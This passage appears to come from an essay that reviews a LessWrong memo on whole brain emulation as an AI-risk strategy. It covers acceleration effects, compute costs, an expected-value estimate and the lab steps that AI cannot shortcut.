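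How much emulation research would speed up AI is uncertain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo, estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3 percent of AI progress and that $100 million would add about 7 percent to the relevant neuroscience. At those rates, the money would speed up AI by 0.2 percent, or less than a day for each year until AGI. The memo also considers a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight and saves AI developers five years. That would raise neuroscience's contribution to 10 percent and the acceleration to two or three days a year.

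These are averages over research that mostly fails to find anything AI developers need, so they don't address the worry that a partly successful project could have a much larger effect. The objection also applies more to some projects than others. A project that reverse-engineers the cortex's learning rules is more likely to help AI developers than one that only maps wiring, and the case against emulation includes the concession that connectomics may be beneficial.

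An emulated person who could think faster than everyone else and edit their own mind would be very powerful and cut off from humanity. Small errors in the emulation's learning rules could change the person's emotions and personality, much as long-term drug use can. Sandberg's model also implies an economic risk. If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, computers may by then be cheap enough to run many emulations at once, leaving workers and governments little warning.

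### Whether emulation would arrive in time

The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and no human emulation before AGI. If AGI came first and took over the research, emulation would still take at least about a year. The first emulations would also be expensive. The memo's estimate starts at 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, 98 percent of them to update 170 trillion synapses. Event-driven methods remove most of this work, after which memory becomes the limit. In the central case, one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors and cost $40,000 an hour.

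At that price, emulated people would cost tens to hundreds of times more than biological ones for the same mental work, and would run at most about five times faster. The memo also questions whether emulated people would be more trustworthy than AI systems, since developers can inspect and test an AI more thoroughly, and nobody knows how a person would react to being emulated.

The memo concludes that investing in emulation before AGI is probably not worthwhile as a way of reducing AI risk. It puts the chance that emulations prove useful and that governments agree to pause AI at 1 percent. In that case, having emulations before the pause collapses would reduce the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Spending $100 million now would raise the chance of having them in time by 0.3 percentage points. The total benefit is therefore

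0.01 × 0.10 × 0.003 = 0.000003, or three in a million.

All three factors are guesses, and a reader who thinks a pause is ten times more likely would calculate a benefit ten times larger. The claim that the dates for AGI and emulation hardly overlap is also too strong if the survey median of 2047 is right, because Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation falls in the same decade. According to the memo, funding on the scale of AI investment could bring emulation forward. Running costs might also fall below the memo's estimate, which uses current rental prices for processors. However, the central case assumes that modellers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm. Nobody has shown this, and the cost doubles if it is false.

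None of these replies justifies the plan to emulate trusted people before AGI arrives. They better support emulation as a long-term project or as something to pursue during a pause. Schons, who took up the subject mainly because of AI risk, now gives more weight to its scientific and medical uses.

### What AI can and cannot speed up

AI has already cut the labour of tracing neurons, and more capable systems could make proofreading almost free, design better experiments and fit models to data. But Schons doubts that these gains will multiply through the whole process, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

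More equipment can speed up some physical steps. Even if AI did everything else in Wellcome's plan for a mouse map instantly, imaging with 20 microscopes would take about five years, but 100 microscopes could reduce this to one year. For a human brain, the memo estimates that a one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes, each combining the speed of one existing design with the resolution of another.

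Other steps have a minimum duration. The memo allows 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons respond and learn, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. These steps mostly have to be done in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The mouse tests are hard to skip, because scanning destroys the brain and a team that failed to record an important molecule could not scan the same brain again. A cautious team might also test the method on monkeys first, which would take longer.

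Learning rules are the most uncertain part. The memo proposes growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and then measuring their molecules. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many the work would take. AI might replace some experiments with molecular simulations, which currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times more per measurement than the experiments do. Researchers would still have to check the simulated rules against living cells, and each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature. If each batch takes two months and depends on the results of the one before, three batches will take at least six months, however many dishes the laboratory can run at once.
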